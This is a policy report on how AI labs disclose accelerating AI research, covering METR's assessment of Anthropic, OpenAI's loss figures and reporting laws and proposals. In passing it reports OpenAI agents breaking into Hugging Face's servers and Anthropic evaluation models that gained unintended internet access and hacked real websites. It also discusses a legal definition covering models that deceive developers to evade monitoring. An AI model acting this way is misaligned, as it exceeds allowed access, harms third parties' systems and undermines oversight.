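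The August report revealed an internal system, Model 2, that outsiders could not have discovered from Anthropic's products. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than the company's best public model, and Anthropic did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the public model, Mythos 5. Withholding Model 2 from customers did not stop it from contributing to faster progress, because Anthropic could still use it in research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

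### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's other assessment of 5 November estimated the size of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but gave METR more than METR had expected. METR was not paid, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not ask to test the unreleased ones.

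METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate was that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

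The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic's models may also have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change. Many of its benchmarks were also close to saturated, so the best models had little room left to improve.

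Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the rate more likely. Mowshowitz compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 that left out the newest internal models. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, because that is when it could begin to speed up research.

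METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part at first. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

That 80% could also help explain why the company and METR reached such different headlines. If the earlier rate was 1 and the current rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would have been 1.2. Progress would then be twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as without AI. Anthropic's public statement compared the current rate with the rate without AI, while its warning threshold compared it with the earlier rate.

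METR also found no clear sign that a shortage of data or computing power was about to slow progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

### What METR could publish

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks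 and forecasts.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to make faster progress.

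This is a stronger reason for secrecy than a drug company usually has, because publishing a research method could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in withholding the method, and was about to sell shares to the public. The reason also applies more to some redactions than to others. A description of a new training technique could help a competitor, but an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving reveals much less. Goldstein and Sapra made a similar distinction when they proposed publishing banks' stress test results but keeping the Federal Reserve's models secret.

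Readers could not check the hidden evidence themselves, and those who had seen it did not all agree. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of evaluators with the same access could have tested METR's judgement without making anything public. Mowshowitz instead favoured having Congress subpoena the full report.

Four of METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 suggest that deeper access came with more secrecy.

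| Subject and date of METR's review | What METR used | Redactions to METR's review | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May | February risk report and some non-public material | None that METR had to comment on | Risk very low, but the report did not show it |
| Misalignment, October | Internal risk report only | None | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| Automated research, November | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Some, which METR described | Risk low in July, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |
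| Acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Most of the most informative evidence | Progress about twice as fast |

The May entry partly reflects what METR was checking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review altogether but did not remove anything. That review contained little that a competitor could use.

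METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation in a way that a bank examiner does not depend on a bank's. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed that the company publish regular figures on three subjects, one of which was computing power. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These pressures would normally make an evaluator more lenient, so they give no reason to think that METR exaggerated the acceleration.

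### OpenAI's training figures

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure that outsiders could analyse. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training.) If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of p, the loss for that piece is −ln p. The overall loss L is the average across all pieces, and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2.

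METR used the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Each further improvement usually takes more computing power than the last, so the expected trend was a slowdown. The sevenfold figure isn't comparable with METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic, because nobody has established how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's abilities. But it came from another company and another kind of measurement, which makes it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic only reflected the choice of benchmarks.

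OpenAI had chosen what to publish, and the figures alone could not explain the fall. If AI had written much of the code in the test, for instance, that code might have been unusually easy for a newer model to predict. But METR could do its analysis without asking OpenAI's permission, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat it.

The figures soon became part of a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. On 30 November they suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

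Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more capable, much as New York's surgeons could improve their published death rates without treating patients better.

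Within twelve days, publication had prompted an outside analysis, a proposal, a technical objection and comparable data from a competitor, but none of these had yet slowed the development of any model.

### Warnings to the government

AI companies have also confidentially given the US government evidence of new capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic told federal agencies about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the *New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

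On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Confidential reporting seems justified at this stage, as it is for a software flaw without a patch. But restricting access does not fix the vulnerable systems. Their maintainers will eventually need to know what to change, and others may find the same weaknesses first. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), arguing for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Outsiders don't know when the companies told the government,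 so they cannot judge how quickly either acted.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is easier to assess. Anthropic judged that the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, so it withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

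The delay gave defenders about two months' advantage, if competitors did not release an equally capable model in the meantime, but it did not give them enough people to make the repairs. By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, or about 4%, and another 4,866 that had been reported to developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the other flaws may have been minor or recently reported, but the numbers resemble the backlog expected when AI finds flaws faster than small teams can repair them.

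Government testing may have become less open. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, was reportedly ordered in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on their capabilities. Its evaluation framework is also secret and is now the subject of a lawsuit. If the reports have stopped, officials may know as much about new models as before, but outsiders can no longer compare the government's results with a company's own or notice when officials have failed to act on a warning they have seen.

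### Which disclosures changed conduct

The four dates can be filled in only partly for these cases.

| Evidence | Detection | Notice to an outside body | Action that lowered the risk | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster research at Anthropic | By mid-August | METR, from 12 August | None known | Partly in August, more fully on 5 November |
| Falling loss at OpenAI | During 2026 | Not known | None yet | 22 November |
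| Cryptographic weaknesses | Not known | US agencies, by early December | Restricted access, date not known | Early December |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | By April | Selected organisations, April | Restricted release, April | April |

Unlike a supervisor, METR can publish a conclusion but cannot order a company to do anything. Its conclusion did not visibly change what Anthropic did, but it did change what outsiders believed. Mowshowitz reports that many people now expected powerful AI sooner, and that one well-known forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If specialists had underestimated the pace this badly, legislators relying on public information probably had too.

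The disclosures that did change conduct concerned specific dangers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the harm it could do to other people's computers, and both companies limited access to their cryptographic findings. Mowshowitz writes that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed, led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that three incidents involved hacking real websites. It had not noticed this before. Publicity about one organisation led another to look for the same problem, much as Johnson found with press releases about unsafe workplaces.

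Faster research is harder to act on. Anthropic's leaders knew about it before METR did, so ignorance cannot explain why they continued. On 12 September, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to improve models more slowly. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if its closest competitors verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would just change who was in the lead. Publishing evidence of acceleration does not remove that obstacle, and may make it worse if competitors conclude that they are falling behind. Publication can help if it persuades companies or governments to agree on a limit, which is what Altman and Brockman proposed.

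Delay also does more harm when progress is faster. The public waited 83 days after Anthropic's August report for METR's assessment. At twice the old pace, the company could have made as much progress in that time as it once made in about five and a half months. If a danger is 24 months away and a supervisor needs 15 months to notice it and decide what to do, the supervisor has nine months left to act. If the pace doubles, the danger arrives after 12 months, three months before the supervisor decides what to do.

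### A short record with no comparison group

By 5 December, METR's assessment had been public for 30 days and OpenAI's figures for less than two weeks. Bank supervisors often take more than a year to close a finding, so it would be unfair to conclude that publication had failed. Nobody can yet say whether any action came in time, because the main harm that people fear from faster AI research has not happened.

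We can't compare these companies with a similar one that kept its evidence secret, because there isn't one. There are only a few leading AI companies, and events such as the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares affected all of them within a few months. If Anthropic slows down next year, METR's report will be only one of several possible reasons. As with banks, confidential reporting may also succeed without leaving a public trace.

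Better comparisons may become possible. Anthropic has said it will give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff. If other companies do the same at different times, researchers could compare how quickly each one responds to the same kind of warning before and after the evaluators arrive. The reported order to CAISI could allow a test in the other direction, comparing models CAISI examined before June 2026 with later ones. Both comparisons would need records of when each company first saw a problem, which only the companies now have.

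## Laws and proposals for reporting AI capability gains

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain dangers to officials, but most of the incidents these laws cover involve harm that has already happened. So a company whose research suddenly becomes twice as fast may not have to report it. Several groups have proposed ways to close this gap, but they disagree about whether companies should report to the government in confidence or inform the public.

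### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safeguards and officials get some means of checking them. The bill requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the model's risk assessments. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

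Reports on models that a company keeps for its own use are more confidential. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators amended the bill to replace publication of these assessments with confidential summaries, limit some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

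New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, with shorter deadlines and higher penalties for repeat violations. The European Union relies on its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, that shows developers how to comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
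| Trigger for an urgent report | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident, such as a death or major cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
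| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests, with anonymous yearly totals | Same, with totals from 2028 | Limits on sharing internal-use summaries | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Power | Fines up to $1 million | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same fines, plus yearly outside audits | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and power to restrict or recall a model |

The Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) describe the Illinois law's deadlines and audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay the report by putting off a final conclusion.

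California's law does not give anyone the power to halt a dangerous model. For any company large enough to be fined under it, the maximum fine is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. New York requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts in order to operate in the state, but the statement does not cover what their models can do.

New York's law is more flexible in other ways. The developer needs the office's agreement to change the three-month schedule, and the office can share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's list of reports that officials may share includes incident and whistleblower reports but not these summaries. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It might therefore be able to require reports on the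 pace of AI research without a new law. California's yearly review of SB 53 is narrower because it must consider which models and companies the law should cover but need not consider the definition of an incident.

### An incident outside the definition

The incident rules failed an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. A California official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

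*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why reporting the break-in may not have been mandatory. The states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in may have met some of these conditions, but it is much less clear that it met all of them. New York's shorter deadline would not have helped, because its definition is identical.

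Officials often need a report to find out whether an incident meets such conditions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a basic report of anything likely to change the government's or public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected result or a security failure. A short notice could come first and the details later, so engineers could focus on containing the problem.

OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The change would cover only conduct by a model that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so it would not apply to a model that only makes research faster.

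The request came in the last days of the legislative session. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

The European code might have required a report of the break-in within five days, its deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. But the attack involved an unreleased model as well as a public one, and the AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. European officials can share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so Arnold and Llerena think US officials might learn of some dangers from the EU.

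### What happens when there is no incident

If a developer's models start to improve twice as fast and nobody gets hurt, none of the three states' incident deadlines applies. California requires the developer to publish a risk summary only if it releases a model to outsiders.

The quarterly summary might mention the change, but only if the company has assessed it as a catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only an assessment creates a duty to report, companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments.

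A company's own framework could also impose a duty. SB 53 penalises a large developer that does not follow its framework, so if the developer commits there to some action when research reaches a certain speed, that commitment becomes enforceable. But the company sets the threshold and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Much may depend on the wording, as Anthropic's warning threshold for a doubling of progress shows.

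The European code comes somewhat closer to requiring advance warning. It asks companies to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. The AI Act also requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once the computation used to train a model meets a threshold. A gain from better algorithms alone would not trigger this requirement.

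For now, outsiders mostly depend on companies to volunteer information about capability gains. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This looks like timely action on a capability gain, prompted by the company's own threshold. But outsiders could not check the evidence, and The Next Web cites a journalist's suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its model was while taking credit for restraint.

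### Confidential filings on AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to make reports about AI research automation compulsory but mostly confidential. It published its plan in October 2026, while a federal task force was working on the government's relationship with AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

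Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes reporting rules modeled on those for listed companies. Each developer would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI had automated its research. The filings would rely on figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous research and the share of its output that a person reviews. A company's estimates of how many hours of researchers' work AI had replaced would only supplement these figures, so staff polls would count for less.

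The government would keep the filings confidential and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would publish summaries of only their safety, evaluation and oversight work, and the government would publish an annual report combining the companies' data. No company would face a penalty just for a truthful disclosure, which protects candour better than bank supervision does.

ARI would also let senior officials act on what they learn by ordering a company to stop developing or using a model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

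A doubling of research speed would probably not meet that standard, because severe harm might follow only months later, if at all. But the plan would also require each company's framework to include conditions for stopping development, subject to minimum federal standards. If one of those minimum standards required safeguards before research could exceed a certain pace, officials could act before the danger became imminent.

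### Publishing the figures

The Institute for Progress, a policy research group, wants companies to publish much of the data that ARI would keep confidential. Its list includes the difference in capability between a company's internal and public models, the computing power used for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people, and how often people review AI's work. It also asks how much of the progress comes from sources such as better algorithms, better data or more computing power. Outside researchers could use these figures to test a company's claims and make their own forecasts.

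The Institute notes that AI companies used to be more open. OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training data in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how models improve with more computing power and data. But the Institute opposes a law requiring companies to publish data on research automation, and would limit legal requirements to risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave.

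This voluntary approach conflicts with one of the Institute's own principles, that more cautious companies should not be put at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena observe that a company that volunteers information faces more scrutiny than one that stays silent. If one company publishes evidence of faster research and three others do not, critics and legislators will concentrate on the first. A uniform requirement would remove that disadvantage, whether the filings were public or confidential.

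According to Arnold and Llerena, the evaluation group METR has argued for reports at regular intervals instead of before each release, partly because a launch date gives a company a reason to rush its assessment. Regular reports also suit research automation better, since a company can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

### Bills before legislators

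The federal AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would directly cover some capability gains that cause no incident. The Institute for Progress quotes a clause that would require a report if an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But a model that writes code or runs an experiment at an engineer's request is responding to a prompt, so a company could automate most of its research this way without a clear duty to report. A trigger based on how fast models are improving would avoid this problem.

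The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require public frameworks, periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill resembles the state laws and shares their emphasis on catastrophe. A revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

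California legislators introduced two relevant bills on 7 December. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes AB 1 as a way to strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would go much further by limiting the computing power companies can devote to AI research and delaying the use of new models in that research. It might also limit how quickly capabilities could advance. Mowshowitz supports both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

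Officials could enforce a speed limit only if they could measure speed reliably, so SB 27 would make accurate reporting more important. It would also give companies a stronger reason to understate how fast they were progressing.

### Trade secrets, racing and security

Companies can reasonably object that their figures might help competitors. The Institute for Progress replies that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends. It concedes that some breakthroughs should stay secret, but argues that the public interest in figures about a single company's use of AI in research outweighs the commercial cost.

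That argument is stronger for an overall rate of progress than for a breakdown by stage of training, from which a competitor might learn where to look for gains. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later use the originals to check whether a redaction was justified.

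Publication might also make companies race, because a company that learns a competitor has doubled its pace may cut back on safety work to catch up. Confidential filings reduce this danger, but companies might need the withheld information to slow down together. Anthropic, for example, wants proof that its competitors are holding back before it pauses. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily. An agreement would therefore need someone to check every company, though competitors might need to see only whether each had complied.

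The security objection also applies to confidential filings. A single office holding details of every leading developer's research would be an attractive target for spies. California limits access to staff who need to know, and ARI would require security to match the sensitivity of the material. Sending the government only rates and percentages would also be safer. Inspectors could read the underlying records at the company, much as nuclear regulators were allowed to read the industry's private reviews of power plants but not to take copies.

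### How the designs compare with other industries

Reporting has worked best elsewhere when someone with the power to intervene could also understand the evidence and was independent enough to act on it. It also helped to have agreed measures, a firm deadline and someone outside both the firm and its supervisor who could check their conclusions.

| Design | Power | Competence | Independence | Agreed measures of pace | Deadline for a capability gain | Second reader |
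|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Fines | New to the task | Company assesses itself | None | None beyond the quarterly summary | None for internal-use summaries |
| New York | Fines and new reporting rules | New office, paid for by developers | Company assesses itself | None yet | None beyond the quarterly summary | Other agencies, if the office shares |
| Illinois | Fines | New to the task | Outside auditors from 2028 | None | None beyond regular summaries | Auditors |
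| EU code | Fines and recall | Specialist office | Officials can run their own tests | Company chooses | None specific to research speed | Outside evaluators in some cases |
| ARI | Emergency orders, fines | Needs a large new staff | Government examiners | Set by regulation | Four business days | Accredited verifiers, if enough exist |
| Institute for Progress | None from publication itself | Depends on readers | Company chooses what to publish | Suggested list | None | Anyone |

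California's main weakness is its limited power, followed by its limited expertise. The Office of Emergency Services collects the reports through a portal run by its cybersecurity centre, but judging whether an AI company's research has become dangerously fast takes different skills from cybersecurity. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates its own development. One of the paper's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing for these experts with the companies it oversees.

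A lack of competence would also be the main practical obstacle to ARI's plan. The Institute for Progress says the federal centre that tests AI models would need at least $84 million a year, and has recommended 184 staff. ARI would let accredited private firms do some of the checking, but only once enough of them exist. To protect these firms' independence, a government fund financed by companies' fees would pay them, and the government would eventually choose one of the two firms that examine each kind of risk.

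There is less agreement about what to measure. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested faster progress with its recent models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If companies could choose their own measures, two making the same progress could report very different speeds. ARI would let regulators set the measurement rules, which would make the filings comparable. Regulators would have to revise the rules often as models mastered the old tests.

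ARI models part of its oversight on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks. But as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed, supervisors can know about a bank's weaknesses and still act too late. ARI sets a deadline for companies to tell the government about faster research, but none for the government to decide how to respond. The state laws don't set a deadline for that decision either. Without a public decision date, outsiders could not tell whether an agency was studying a warning or ignoring it.

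The annual combined report would reveal little about any one company. Suppose four of five companies are progressing at their old pace and the fifth has doubled its pace. The average is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.2, so the report would show a 20% acceleration but not the doubling, which is the most important fact. Publishing the highest figure without the company's name would reveal the doubling, although competitors might guess which company it was.

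### A doubling of pace, dated step by step

Consider an invented developer whose staff confirm on Monday 1 February 2027 that its models are improving twice as fast as before. It sent its last quarterly filing on 15 January, so the next is due on 15 April. If a delay lasts d days and progress is s times as fast as before, the company makes as much progress during the delay as it once made in

s × d ÷ 30.4 months,

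since an average month has 30.4 days. Here s is 2. The table shows the latest date for telling officials if each deadline applied to this discovery.

| Rule | Latest date | Delay | Progress in months at the old rate | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 4 February | 3 days | 0.2 | No, because there is no incident |
| Four business days (ARI) | 5 February | 4 days | 0.3 | Yes, if it became law |
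| 15 days (California) | 16 February | 15 days | 1.0 | No, because there is no incident |
| Quarterly (California, New York) | 15 April | 73 days | 4.8 | Only if the company has assessed it as a catastrophic risk |

The difference between three and four days hardly matters, and even the 15-day rule would allow less than a month's additional progress, measured at the old rate, compared with the four-day rule. Under quarterly filing alone, a company that made its discovery the day after filing could wait about three months to report it. In that time, it would make as much progress as it used to make in six months.

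However, the deadlines run only from the discovery. Suppose the pace had doubled on 1 October 2026 and the staff needed four months of results to be confident. Before any deadline began to run, the company would have made progress that would have taken 8.1 months at the old rate. It could also avoid triggering the deadlines by not checking for a change. Quarterly filings with compulsory measurements would help, because the company would have to check its pace every three months whether or not it suspected a change. That is a good reason to combine them with the four-day rule, as ARI proposes.

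If officials then took 90 days to decide how to respond, the company would make as much further progress as it used to make in 5.9 months. Its total progress between the change in pace and the decision, measured in months at the old pace, would be 14.3 under the four-day rule, 15.0 under a 15-day rule and 18.8 with quarterly filings alone. Half of that progress would have happened anyway at the old pace, but the rest would reduce the time left to prepare.

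The public might wait much longer to learn of the doubling. California's yearly totals count incidents and whistleblowers' reports, so they would not show it. If ARI's first combined report came out on 31 January 2028, nearly a year after the discovery, readers would still see only an average. By then, the company would have made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. Under the Institute for Progress's plan, the company could publish the figure on the day it was confirmed or not publish it at all.
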